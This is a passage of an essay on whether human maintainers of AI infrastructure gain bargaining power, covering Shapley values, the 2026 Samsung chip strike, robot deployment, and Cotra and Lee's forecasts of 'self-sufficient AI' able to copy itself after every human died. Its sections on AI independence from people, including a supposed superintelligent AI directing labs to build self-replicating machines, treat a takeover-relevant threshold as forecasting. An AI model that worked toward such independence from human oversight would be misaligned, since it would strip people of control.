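Critics think even the faster simulation is too slow. The blogger Bayesian Investor objects to its assumption, drawn from the historical record, that machines take over only about 2% of the remaining human tasks each year. Bayesian Investor argues that AI systems now learn many kinds of work at once, a change that data ending between 2017 and 2023 barely reflect. The blogger expects robots that can do general physical labour about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Weak links such as energy would remain, but most of them would not be people, so a low σ would no longer raise wages much.

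Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a more technical criticism of Jones and Tonetti's model. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task, so nobody can aim research at the tasks that are holding up production, though real companies have strong reasons to do so. The model also has no digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human population, and no way for AI to improve itself separately from the rest of technology. Coey admits that suggesting these additions is far easier than building a model that includes them.

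For desk work, the critics have the better evidence. The success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks of a few hours doubled in seven months, which is hard to reconcile with 2% a year. The critics' evidence is weaker for physical work such as replacing a pump. Bayesian Investor's date for capable robots relies on extending trends in cognitive tasks to physical ones, and hardware might not keep up.

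But both critics agree that the scarcest input limits production, and doubt only that human labour will remain the scarcest. If maintainers are going to earn very high wages, they may have one decade or several in which to do so.

### Essential as a group but replaceable one at a time

Under competition, maintainers are paid according to what their employer would lose if one of them left. That can be far less than the loss if they all left. In the first row of the table above, output would be zero without maintainers, yet they get only 10% of the income. By striking together, they can bargain over the whole loss.

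How much they could gain from this depends on who can replace whom. One way to work it out is the *Shapley value*, named after the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley. If the parties join a business one after another, each can be credited with whatever its arrival adds to the income. A party's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of joining.

Take one owner and two maintainers, Ana and Ben, who can earn a total income of 1 from the owner's machines. Suppose that one maintainer is enough to run them. There are six possible orders:

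| Order of joining | Who completes the business |
|---|---|
| Owner, Ana, Ben | Ana |
| Owner, Ben, Ana | Ben |
| Ana, owner, Ben | Owner |
| Ben, owner, Ana | Owner |
| Ana, Ben, owner | Owner |
| Ben, Ana, owner | Owner |

The owner completes the business in four of the six orders and gets 2/3. Ana and Ben each complete it once and get 1/6. Neither has much bargaining power, because the owner can always turn to the other.

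If the machines need both maintainers, the business is complete only when the last party arrives. Each of the three parties comes last in two of the six orders, so each gets 1/3, and Ana and Ben together get 2/3. If Ana and Ben form a union and join or leave only together, the owner and the union are the only two parties, and each gets 1/2.

A union therefore raises Ana and Ben's total from 1/3 to 1/2 if either could do the job alone. If the owner needs both of them, it lowers their total from 2/3 to 1/2, because two people who can each shut down the plant get more by making separate demands. Horn and Wolinsky (1988), in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, found this pattern in a model of bargaining between a firm and two groups of workers, who organise jointly if they are substitutes and separately if they are complements. In a data centre, two crews of electricians would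 gain by bargaining together, while the electricians and the people who maintain the chillers might do better bargaining separately.

The differences grow with the size of the group. With 99 interchangeable maintainers, any one of whom is enough, the owner gets 99% of the income and each maintainer gets about 0.01%. If the machines need all 99, each maintainer gets 1%, the same as the owner. Most workplaces are somewhere in between, since a plant can usually run without one technician but not without half of them.

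The Shapley value is a benchmark for bargaining power, and actual negotiations can turn out quite differently. It doesn't account for how long each side can hold out, how much of the product customers have in stock, or which operations the law allows strikers to stop.

### The Samsung dispute of 2026

Workers at Samsung Electronics in South Korea tested this power in the spring of 2026. *AI turned Samsung into a $1 trillion company* (Liu and Seo, 2026) describes their unusually good position. Samsung is one of the world's three main makers of memory chips, AI companies were desperate for more chips, and Samsung's quarterly profit was more than eight times that of a year earlier. The unions wanted 15% of annual operating profit to go to bonuses permanently, and an end to the cap on bonuses of half of annual pay. SK Hynix, a rival chipmaker, had already agreed to give its employees 10% of operating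 profit, and the average bonus there had reached about $465,000.

In April, many Samsung workers attended a protest and then skipped the night shift. CNA's *Samsung's chip output drops overnight as workers protest over pay, union says* reports the union's estimate that output fell by 18% in memory chips and by 58% in the foundry business, which makes chips to other companies' designs. Samsung declined to comment on the figures. According to Clubic's *Samsung a trouvé la solution aux grèves dans ses usines de mémoire* (2026), the foundry lines depend more on labour, while the memory lines are already highly automated. If the union's figures are right, automation had already taken away much of the memory workers' ability to stop production.

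The unions then planned for more than 48,000 workers to strike for 18 days from 21 May. South Korea's prime minister warned that one day without chip production could cost up to 1 trillion won, or about $668 million. If a stoppage ruined the wafers already in production, the damage to the wider economy could reach 100 trillion won. Thubron explains in *Samsung avoids worst-case strike scenario as court restricts union action* that the government was also considering emergency arbitration, which would have suspended the strike for 30 days.

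Three days before the strike was due to start, a court reduced the unions' leverage. South Korean law requires work that prevents damage to facilities and materials to continue during a strike. Song (2026), in *Court limits Samsung strike over semiconductor risks*, reports that the court counted loading new wafers and managing their flow through the factory as such work. It ordered the unions not to interfere with this work, which had to continue with the usual staff and hours. Each union would have to pay 100 million won for every day it disobeyed. About 7,000 employees would have had to stay at their posts.

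The court kept people at work because the machines cannot run without them, which counts against expecting that dependence to make maintainers powerful. The other strikers could still walk out, and Samsung reportedly believed that the order would not be enough to prevent disruption, but the employees who could have done the most damage by leaving had to stay. A court did much the same at the drug manufacturer Samsung Biologics in October. *Court curbs Samsung Biologics union's second strike, expanding ban to 9 processes* (Kim, 2026) reports that the court raised the number of production processes that must continue during labour disputes there from three to nine.

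Samsung and the unions reached a deal hours before the strike was due to begin. AFP's *Samsung workers approve massive bonus deal after big AI profits* (2026) puts the chip division's annual bonuses at 10.5% of its operating profit in shares, plus 1.5% in cash, for ten years. Jin and Kim (2026), in *AI boom hands Samsung chip workers life-changing bonuses*, report that the share bonuses depend on Samsung making more than 200 trillion won in profit a year until 2028 and 100 trillion a year from then until 2035. Some memory workers could expect about $416,000 in the first year.

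It is hard to say how much of this came from the threat to strike. Part of it was ordinary competition for staff, since SK Hynix was paying far more and the union said foreign companies were trying to hire Samsung's engineers. Management had offered 10% of operating profit before the final talks, though under pressure from the dispute. The workers ended up with a slightly higher percentage, but less than the 15% they had demanded. The bigger change was probably that the payments would continue for ten years.

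According to union estimates in The Korea Herald's *Samsung seals strike-averting wage deal amid bonus backlash* (2026), memory workers could receive about 600 million won each, foundry workers around 200 million, and employees who make phones and appliances only a few million. Yet the night without a full shift had cut foundry output by more than three times the percentage it cut memory output. The largest bonuses would go to workers in the most profitable business, even though it kept running better without them than the foundry did without its workers. One night is not much evidence, and an hour of lost memory production may have cost Samsung more than an hour of lost foundry production. But it suggests that being hard to replace isn't enough to make workers rich unless their business also earns a lot of money for them to share.

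The deal divided the workforce. In a smaller union of employees outside the chip business, only 21% of voters supported it. *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks* (Fan, 2026) reports that, within days, the largest union had lost so many members that it no longer represented a majority. This could weaken the workers in the next round of negotiations.

Other workers in the AI production stack can disrupt it without any rare skill. In June, ready-mixed concrete drivers went on strike and disrupted work at major chip factory sites, according to *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply* (Chen, 2026). Many people can drive a lorry, but builders cannot stockpile concrete before a strike because it has to arrive fresh. Grid operators have even more leverage in this respect, because large amounts of electricity are expensive to store. Miners have less, because their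 customers can use stockpiles for a while.

### High pay as a reason to automate

The more expensive maintainers become, the more worthwhile it is to replace them. In the example with σ = 0.5, a unit of human upkeep costs 0.1 at first and 8.4 once there are 100 machines. A robot that did the same work for 5 would be worth buying only after human upkeep had risen above that price. Once such robots are on sale, maintainers can't charge much more than 5, however scarce they are.

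Bargaining power has the same effect. An owner who could run the plant with robots would keep all of the income, so the owner would pay for the robots up to the amount the maintainers now get. That amount is 1% of the income when 99 interchangeable maintainers compete with one another and 50% when they bargain as a single union, so forming a union makes the robots worth fifty times as much to the owner.

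Models of automation also suggest that when a low σ gives maintainers high pay, everyone else has a strong reason to end it. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm switches to machines as soon as they do a task more cheaply than people, and in the future where machines end up doing everything, rising wages finally make the last tasks worth automating. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) adds that when tasks are complements, investment flows towards those for which companies have little data, so automation keeps spreading. Companies have little data on much of upkeep, because technicians' tacit knowledge is not in any database. Coey's point about aiming research at bottlenecks leads to the same conclusion.

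But high pay can't bring about automation that engineers don't know how to achieve. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American private business has automated roughly 2% of its remaining human tasks a year since 1950, and slightly less since 2000, even though wages have risen a great deal. Data centre operators who struggle to fill technician jobs would presumably buy a robot technician if a good one existed.

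Samsung's behaviour since the dispute fits the idea that leverage undermines itself. In June, Clubic reported that the company was speeding up a plan to run its chip factories without workers by 2030. Samsung had just opened a data-sharing system to more than 60 equipment suppliers so they could diagnose faults remotely instead of sending a technician. On the packaging lines Samsung had already converted, the production workforce had fallen by about 85% and equipment breakdowns by nearly 90%. In September, Samsung set up a team to develop and deploy robots for its chip factories. Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*, expects preventive maintenance to be the first target, which would mean robots doing maintainers' work.

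Samsung would probably be automating even if its workers had never threatened to strike. It has talked about factories without workers since 2023, citing efficiency and quality, and SK Hynix, Intel and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC have similar plans for 2030. The dispute may have sped up the work by a year or two, or hardly at all.

Workers elsewhere in South Korea have noticed the danger. The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026) reports that unions at the carmakers Hyundai and Kia want job guarantees before the companies bring in humanoid robots. Hyundai's union says that no robot may enter the factory without its agreement. Hyundai's workers also went on a partial strike in July for a share of profits, though higher pay would probably give the company more reason to replace them with robots. Samsung's bonus deal runs until 2035, but by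 2030 the company hopes to have factories that don't need the workers who won it.

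## How machines could take over their own upkeep

Even if Samsung manages to run its factories without workers, the factories will still need lithography machines from ASML, electricity from a grid that people run, and quartz that people mine. Automating a factory doesn't automate its suppliers, so AI systems would stop needing people only when every essential part of their supply chain could run without human work.

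### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra calls this *self-sufficient AI*. AI systems meet the test in her January 2026 post if they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died, starting with the chips, power plants, factories and robots already in place.

Machines would first have to keep themselves running by repairing the grid, the buildings and the chips as they wore out. Next they would have to multiply. They could begin by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same hardware, but those gains would run out. After that they would have to mine quartz, turn it into wafers and chips, and build data centres and power stations. To go on growing, they would need new materials and energy sources as the old ones ran short, and they would have to survive rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

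The test depends on what companies have installed as well as on what AI can do. AI might be able to run a power station through robots, but people would still do the work if nobody had bought the robots. If those people died, the grid might fail before the AI could build robots to replace them. Cotra expects installation to lag behind capability by no more than a couple of years, because AI companies adopt new technology eagerly and could take over the work of slow suppliers. She also expects a confusing period in which a few people still do odd jobs around the stack and nobody knows whether the machines could keep running without them.

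### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra's other post for Planned Obsolescence describes three thresholds that a sector of the economy could cross as machines take over its work. The sector reaches *adequacy* when machines alone can produce something, however little. A sector with adequacy reaches *parity* when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would raise output. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a person who joins a chess computer can only slow it down or make it play worse.

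Farming has not reached even adequacy, although Cotra estimates that yields would fall by well over 90% if farmers lost their machines. A sector can therefore depend on machines that would produce nothing without people. The loss from removing the machines and the loss from removing the people add up to more than 100% because much of the harvest needs both.

The table gives made-up figures for a farming region that produces 100 tonnes of grain with people and machines together.

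| Stage | Output without machines | Output without people |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 5 | 0 |
| Adequacy | 5 | 1 |
| Parity | 5 | 6 |
| Supremacy | 5 | 101 |

In a heavily mechanised sector, parity comes soon after adequacy because people without machines produce so little. In chipmaking, they would come at the same time, since nobody can make a modern chip by hand. Supremacy comes much later. A region at parity could still lose 94% of its grain if the farmers left, so the farmers would remain extremely valuable.

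Adequacy isn't enough for self-sufficiency either, because machines must also build replacements at least as fast as they wear out. Suppose machines alone can build five new machines a year for every hundred in use, while fifteen of every hundred wear out. They have reached adequacy because they produce something, but their numbers shrink by a tenth each year and halve about every six and a half years.

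Cotra expects AI research to cross the thresholds before AI production does. She guesses that research will reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. The resulting AI systems would need far less data to learn a new skill, including how to operate a robot or run a mine. The remaining work would mostly be building enough robots and putting AI in enough places. Her case for rapid automation of physical work, including the upkeep of pumps and power lines, therefore depends heavily on research progressing as she expects.

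### Closure and the lunar factory

Long before modern AI, engineers were asking how much of itself a machine system could make. They use the term *closure* for the fraction of its own parts and repairs that a system can supply. A robot that completes a copy of itself by inserting one fuse has reproduced only in a trivial sense, because somebody else made the fuse and the rest of the copy.

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a factory that a team working for NASA designed in the summer of 1980. The factory would build copies of itself on the Moon. A rocket would deliver a 100-ton "seed" of mining robots, chemical processing equipment, workshops and computers. The seed would dig up lunar soil, extract metals and other materials, and make more machinery. If it produced its own weight each year and every copy did the same, the machinery would weigh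 as much as 512 seeds after nine years.

The team distinguished closure in matter, energy and information. The factory must make its own parts, power itself and direct its own work. A lunar factory that made all its parts but took instructions from engineers on Earth would lack closure in information. Besides making the right kinds of parts, the factory must make enough of them and make them quickly.

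Each gap that designers close can open another. If the factory can't make ball bearings, they add a bearing machine, which may contain a cutting tool that the factory can't make. Whether the process ends depends on how many new kinds of part each addition brings. Suppose the first design has 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires machinery that adds an average of m kinds not already in the design. If the same average holds for every round of additions, the total is:

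1,000 + 1,000m + 1,000m² + … = 1,000 / (1 − m)

The factory needs 2,000 kinds of part if m is 0.5 and 10,000 if m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the number of kinds it needs has no limit. The team judged complete closure achievable in principle because the world's industry already makes all its own machines. But that industry includes people, and the team described an industrial nation as a self-replicating organism made up of people and machines. The smallest machine economy that could do the same without people was unknown.

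Complete closure would also require a factory to process far more lunar soil for each kilogram of new machinery than nearly complete closure would. The team calculated the amounts using three estimates of what the machinery would contain.

| Basis for the estimate | Chemical elements needed | Soil per kilogram for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| The team's lunar factory | 18 | 45 kg |
| Average American use of materials | 28 | 1,631 kg |
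| A fuller list of American industrial materials | 84 | 2,984 kg |

In all three cases, the factory could get more than 90% of its materials from between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil. Most of the digging would be for small amounts of rare elements. The lunar factory did best because its designers chose machines that used few elements. A machine economy might therefore become self-sufficient sooner with simpler equipment than people use now.

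Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had put achievable closure at 90% to 96%. Engineers called the remaining 4% to 10% "vitamin parts", because the factory would need small quantities of them from outside. Their examples were microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light and hard to make. The lunar team thought it might be cheaper to send these from Earth than to make the factory fully independent.

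For AI systems, the missing microelectronics would be the chips they run on. A robot colony that made every girder, motor and cable but no chips might produce 99% of its own parts by weight and still be unable to make the hardware for another AI system. Weight is therefore a poor measure of how close AI is to independence.

NASA never built even a demonstration of a self-replicating machine. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, recount that Robert Frosch, the head of NASA, said in 1979 that engineers could develop one in "a decade or so". The new administration that took over in 1981 did not fund the work. Because nobody made a serious attempt to fulfil Frosch's forecast, its failure is weak evidence about how hard the job is.

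The team had planned to begin with a robot arm that assembled another arm and its computer from ready-made sections. Later versions would start from smaller components, and eventually the arms would build the machines that make the components. Robot makers today are near the first stage. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* notes that Tesla and Figure AI intend to use robots on the lines that build their robots. Those lines will still depend on other firms for motors, sensors and chips.

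### Why a small human share can limit everything

Vitamin parts limit growth even when they are a tiny share of each machine. Suppose people can make enough parts each year to equal 100 whole machines, and every new machine needs a fraction h of human-made parts. Then the number of machines that anyone can build in a year is at most:

100 / h

| Human-made share of each machine (h) | Most machines per year |
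|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 |
| 4% | 2,500 |
| 1% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 0% | No limit from human-made parts |

Lowering h from 4% to 1% quadruples production, but the number of machines is still capped until h reaches zero. If production is limited to 10,000 machines a year and each lasts ten years, there can never be more than 100,000 at once, and there will be fewer if repairs also use human-made parts.

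The cap can rise if people make more parts, perhaps with help from the machines, so the machines could multiply for a long time while still depending on people. If people were gone, a ten-year stockpile of human-made parts would give the machines ten years to learn to make their own, or perhaps longer if they rationed the parts. But the machines can survive indefinitely without people only if h reaches zero.

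Machines could therefore seem close to self-sufficiency for years while still depending on people. A survey might find that machines did 99% of the work in the stack, but everything could still stop if people didn't do the other 1%.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about how long AI will take to become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years, and she wrote in her January post that it might happen within five. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance of it happening within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

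Cotra's forecast assumes that companies automate physical and intellectual work at the same time and that AI becomes much more intelligent overall. Lee's forecast draws on years of reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from Starship delivered lunch. They worked well, and he expected them to be everywhere soon. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, human help and thin margins slowed their spread.

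*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) gives an even longer estimate. It lists 21 technologies that AI would need to sustain itself, from self-repair to getting raw materials, and concludes that complete independence could take more than a century, although human help could speed it up considerably. The list is useful, but the estimate is a poor guide because it relies on difficulty ratings that language models gave, on a scale that tied each rating to a number of years.

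### Robot hands and robot brains

Companies already make tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but few do much useful work. Cotra thinks the main problem is the AI that controls them. If so, better AI could make existing bodies useful quite suddenly. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate, especially the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up an egg without crushing it, but such delicate work is much harder for robots than dancing.

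Collier, the moderator, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train a robot. One reply is that robots can use different senses. Self-driving cars' cameras are worse than human eyes in some ways, but the cars also have lidar, which measures distance with lasers.

Robot hands have improved since Brooks made this argument. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026) reports that AgiLink, a spin-off of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, has produced more than 15,000 hands and launched one with touch sensors over its entire surface. This weakens the objection that the sensors don't exist, but it doesn't show that such a hand can feel a connector click into place as well as a technician can.

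Some upkeep may not need a human-like hand. Researchers at Microsoft built a system with two industrial arms, one to move tangled cables out of the way and the other to plug in a transceiver, a small device that connects a server to the network. The system completed the whole job on real equipment. This supports Cotra's position, because the system did fiddly work in a data centre without copying the human hand. It also fits Lee's expectation that companies will mostly use robots designed for particular jobs.

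Cotra expects robots' brains to develop as language models did. Programmers once automated arithmetic and chess separately, but training on a very broad range of text then taught models to code, converse and write essays at about the same time. She expects a broad range of physical training to teach robots mining, construction and repair in the same way.

Robot makers are working on machines that could do upkeep. AgiBot has introduced a general-purpose robot model, GO-3 Preview. Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) describes humanoids that combine a robot maker's control software with a language model from State Grid, a Chinese electricity company. They read a work order, find their way to an electrical cabinet and inspect it, and they are already in use in several provinces. Inspection is a real part of grid upkeep, but inspecting equipment from a written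 order is easier than repairing an unfamiliar fault.

### Breakdowns and the number of robots

Lee's second objection to current robot bodies is that they wear out and cost too much to fix. A robot is of little use if an elbow motor grinds down after a week and the whole machine has to go back to the factory. A human body can work for decades and heals small injuries by itself.

The effect of a weekly breakdown depends on how long the repair takes. Suppose each robot fails once in every 168 hours of work and another robot needs 20 hours to fix it. The fleet would spend about 12% of its working time on repairs and have 88% left for other jobs. If each repair took 168 hours, the robots would have no time for other jobs. A fleet of unreliable robots could therefore sustain itself if repairs were quick and spare parts were plentiful, but making those parts raises the problem of closure again.

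Sales figures don't show how long robots last, because a robot that fails in its first week counts the same as one that works for ten years. Some reports point to problems in daily use. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* reports that many workers complain that Meta's autonomous robots spend far too long charging. IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) notes that shops need robots to work around the clock, which exposes reliability problems that laboratory tests miss.

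Shipments of humanoid robots are rising fast, though estimates of the total differ. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 worldwide, up nearly 300% on a year earlier. TechNode (2026) gives about 19,100. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports a Chinese industry group's figure of over 30,000 from Chinese firms alone, and Global Times reports another Chinese count of more than 40,000. The highest count is about twice the lowest, but even the lowest is nearly four times TechNode's figure for the same months of 2025.

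Lee thinks that going from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots would take ten to twenty years. When Cotra asked whether one could extrapolate if production of good robots doubled every year, he agreed that manufacturing growth becomes quite predictable once it starts. TechNode forecasts 60,000 shipments in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, which is growth of about 70% a year. If that rate continued, cumulative production would pass 100 million in 2039. If production instead doubled every year from 2026, it would pass that total in 2036, when factories would be making about 61 million robots a year, comparable to the car industry's output.

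Both dates fall well within Lee's twenty years, so manufacturing speed alone can't justify his forecast. It depends on the bodies remaining inadequate, or on demand running out before production reaches that level. Fortune (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm Omdia that shipments could pass 1 million a year by the early 2030s, which would still be far short of it.

The steep rise in humanoid shipments shows that companies can make the robots in quantity, but it is much weaker evidence that robots are replacing maintainers, given what buyers use them for. Counterpoint found that over 60% of humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, performance, research or collecting data, while manufacturing took 13% and warehouses and logistics 5%. TechNode puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70%, but "commercial" is a broad label. According to IT Home, most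 of the growth in the third quarter came from places such as parks and shops. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots at one chain of theme parks by the end of the year, whereas smart factories and warehouses are still testing them.

### Special-purpose robots and the last 1% of the job

Lee expects a simpler machine to be cheaper and more durable than a humanoid for most tasks. A robot bolted to the floor might do 95% to 99% of a job while a person brings it parts and fixes it. Companies would then use both to expand production, and people would remain essential even as their share of the work became tiny. Cotra accepts that specialised machines could automate much of the work, but thinks general-purpose robots will be needed for the wide variety of remaining tasks.

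Meta's data centres currently look more like Lee's picture. TechRadar describes a finger-like robot that presses power buttons, two-armed robots in Iowa that handle cables under human supervision, and an arm on a lift in Ohio that Meta is testing for reseating components. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) lists the suppliers as Watney Robotics, Kinova and ABB. Meta is also testing an inventory-tracking robot to find failed equipment, but tbreak reports that its camera can't tell a red indicator light from a green one, so people have to do some of the checks.

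One Meta worker feared that robots could replace 80% of data centre technicians. A company spokesman replied that America needs more skilled workers. Both could be right for a while if the number of machines grew fivefold as robots took over 80% of repairs.

Other robots only inspect, and human technicians still make the repairs. *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities* (Jacobs) describes four-legged robots that patrol a data centre in Utah and warn technicians when equipment overheats. They cost $175,000 to $300,000 each, and the maker says most customers recover the money within 18 months. *Meta’s Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots* (Ticong, 2026) describes construction machines that are helping to build solar power for another Meta site, a job in which a human shape would be no help.

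A specialised robot can also take over a larger maintenance job. Global Times reports on magnetic robots that climb steel storage tanks, grind the coating off the welds and test them for cracks. On a large spherical tank, this work takes people between 15 days and a month and requires scaffolding, while the robots finish in four days without it. People still bring the robots to the tank, but they no longer do the most laborious part of the work.

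Factory designers have been trying for decades to reduce the number of workers that factories still need. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a Japanese study from the 1970s that proposed a factory with a crew of 10 in place of about 750 workers, a cut of nearly 99%. They also report that the machinery maker Fanuc planned to open a plant in 1980 where robots would make robots "virtually without human intervention", with 100 supervisory staff. Fanuc expected to need 200 people once output had roughly quadrupled, so even under this optimistic plan the workforce would have grown with production, though more slowly. The 85% cut on Samsung's converted packaging lines is also large but incomplete.

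Lee therefore has good reason to expect the last few percent to be hard to automate. But the tasks that make up his 1% depend on the price and reliability of robots. A person carries a box between two machines because a robot to do it costs too much or breaks too often, and a cheap, reliable humanoid would take over the job. This is why Lee treats humanoids as the early warning that people could lose this work. If robotics advances quickly but companies buy few humanoids, he will take it as a sign that people are keeping an essential role.

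### Tacit knowledge and the profit from replacing people

Even machines with excellent hands would need to know what to do in a chip factory. Cotra answers Lee's worry about tacit knowledge by suggesting that AI could be trained on it or could learn by trial and error. Evidence from late 2026 gives more support to the first answer. The Chinese firm Galbot, for example, runs robots in shops and uses data from real sales to improve the AI that controls them. Ordinary work can thus supply training data, at least where mistakes are easy to correct, as when a robot hands a customer the wrong box of medicine. A robot that experiments with a lithography machine could ruin it.

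Lee also questions whether the profit is large enough. Replacing the workers in a chip factory would save their wages, but he isn't sure that the factory would make chips any faster. Cotra replies that the profit lies in building more factories. AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, and a shortage of trained people is one reason new factories are slow to open. Lee grants that more factories would be profitable, but he suspects that what new factories lack is tacit knowledge, in which case robots that can do routine physical work won't help much.

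Data centre operators have a clearer motive to automate maintenance, because they are short of technicians and lose money every hour they wait for one. Microsoft Research says that conventional repairs can take many hours or days, and it is developing robots that clean and install optical fibres and handle network parts. A robot already at the rack could start immediately, and the time saved may be worth more to the operator than the technician's wages.

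The motive to automate is much weaker further up the supply chain. Collier pointed out that AI depends on thousands of components whose makers have less reason to train a robot for their own peculiar process. A small firm that makes one kind of valve might save only two salaries by automating. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to solve this, since a robot that can learn most jobs doesn't need a special development programme for each. If she is wrong, these suppliers could keep h above zero long after the chip factories have automated.

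### Routes that need no humanoids

AI might become self-sufficient through tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, rather than through robots of steel and plastic. Cotra can imagine a superintelligent AI directing people and robots in biology laboratories until they produce such machines. The machines might grow from common elements such as carbon and oxygen, without today's supply chain of mines, chip factories and power plants.

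Living cells show that something very small can repair and copy itself from simple materials, but not that anyone can design a cell-like machine that also runs an AI. Lee compares the problem with flight. Engineers have built aeroplanes that are faster and larger than birds, but they can't build an artificial bird that is as efficient as a real one and can land on a branch. He accepts that enough smart AI would probably find a way, but thinks this might need a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop.

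None of the robot trials provides evidence about this route. Even if humanoids need people to repair them for the next fifty years, machines could become self-sufficient sooner if AI finds a way to do without humanoids. Cotra thinks it is hard to be confident that the chance of this is very low, and that chance accounts for part of the difference between the two forecasts.

### Findings that would change the forecasts

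Cotra would want to know why robot hands fall short. If a laboratory could build an excellent hand for $100 million, the problem would be cost, which mass production might solve. If nobody could build one at any price, she would have to lengthen her forecast for the robot route. She would also lengthen it if general-purpose robot models stopped improving, or if little more of the AI production stack were automated over two or three years.

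Lee would shorten his forecast if the number of humanoids rose sharply, even if they weren't very good, because owners could adapt their equipment to clumsy hands by fitting bigger knobs. He would also look for lower prices and easier repairs. Shipments have now multiplied several times in a year, which by his own criteria should shorten his forecast somewhat. Shipments of robots that entertain or assist in shops should affect it less than repeat orders from factories that have worn out their first batch.

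Lee's figure of less than 10% within twenty years looks too low, because robots already do parts of the upkeep in data centres and on the grid, and production could reach his 100 million well before 2046. Cotra's ten years looks short for complete closure, which requires machines to succeed at every obscure supplier as well as at the big chip factories. Machines will probably do most upkeep some years before they can do all of it.

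Counterpoint expects factories and logistics companies to start buying noticeably more humanoid robots in the first half of 2027. The most useful figures from those sites would be how long each robot runs between failures, how many hours a person spends on each repair, and how often another robot can do the repair instead.

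## Human pay once machines can do the upkeep

A human technician may keep working even when a robot can repair a cooling pump, because the robot costs money to run and its owner may have something more valuable for it to do. But the cost of a robot repair limits what the technician can charge.

Pay for some desk work is already subject to a limit of this kind. Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, calculates the limit from the computing an AI system needs to do an hour of human work, the rental price of the chips, and how productive the person is compared with the AI. At 2024 and 2025 prices, Zhu's illustrative limits run from 5 cents an hour for simple tasks, such as sorting documents, to $10 an hour for tasks that need a leading AI model and at which people are still twice as productive as the AI.

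Once robots can do repairs, their cost limits what a human technician can charge. Suppose a repair robot costs $60,000, lasts three years and works 6,000 hours a year. That comes to $3.33 an hour before electricity and the robot's own repairs, so a technician who works twice as fast could charge about $6.67 an hour. This limit would rise if robots were scarce, but not if only technicians were.

### Why machines would take over essential work

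The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo extends this reasoning to the whole economy. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, starts with a simple formula for each kind of work:

Work done = human work + compute used / compute needed to replace one unit of human work

If 4 units of compute can replace one technician, 100 technicians and 40 units of compute do as much work as 110 technicians.

The model has two premises. The first is that engineers eventually learn to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, which is how Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI). The second is that the world's total compute grows without limit. For physical work, "compute" includes energy, and computers control whatever machinery the job needs. Restrepo therefore assumes that the robot hands and spare parts Cotra and Lee argue about will be available.

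Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck work* must grow without limit in quantity or price for output to grow without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing food and energy and maintaining infrastructure. *Supplementary work*, such as crafts or hospitality, can stay fixed in quantity and bounded in price while output grows without limit.

Under these premises, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. Suppose that only people repair machines and that the number of people stays the same. As the rest of the economy grows, the value of each repair rises without limit. The compute that could do the same repair has a finite cost, which stops rising in the long run. Eventually the repair is worth more than the compute, so firms automate it.

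Supplementary work, such as hotel reception, may never become valuable enough to automate, because an economy can grow without more of it. Fortune (2026) emphasised this side of the paper, reporting that most jobs aren't important enough to automate. This is little comfort to maintainers, since growth can't continue for long without more repairs. The importance of upkeep gives maintainers bargaining power, but in Restrepo's model it also makes their work worth automating, and they lose that power as a result.

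### What happens to output and wages

A small example shows how the change affects pay. Suppose an economy needs computing and repair, and its output is the square root of one multiplied by the other. Machines do the computing, and people supply one unit of repair work. While only people can do repairs:

Output = √(machine compute × human work)

Now suppose that machines can do repairs too, at 4 units of compute for each unit of human work. The economy can then divide its compute between the two jobs, and at the best division:

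Output = (machine compute + 4 × human work) / 4

People and machines used to multiply each other's output, but now they add to it separately.

| Machine compute | Output if only people repair | Wage | Output if machines can repair | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 26 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 2,501 | 1 |

As long as only people can do repairs, they get half the income, so their wage rises as machines multiply. Once machines can do repairs, a unit of human work saves 4 units of compute, each of which could produce a quarter of a unit of output. The wage therefore stays at 1 unit of output, however much the economy grows.

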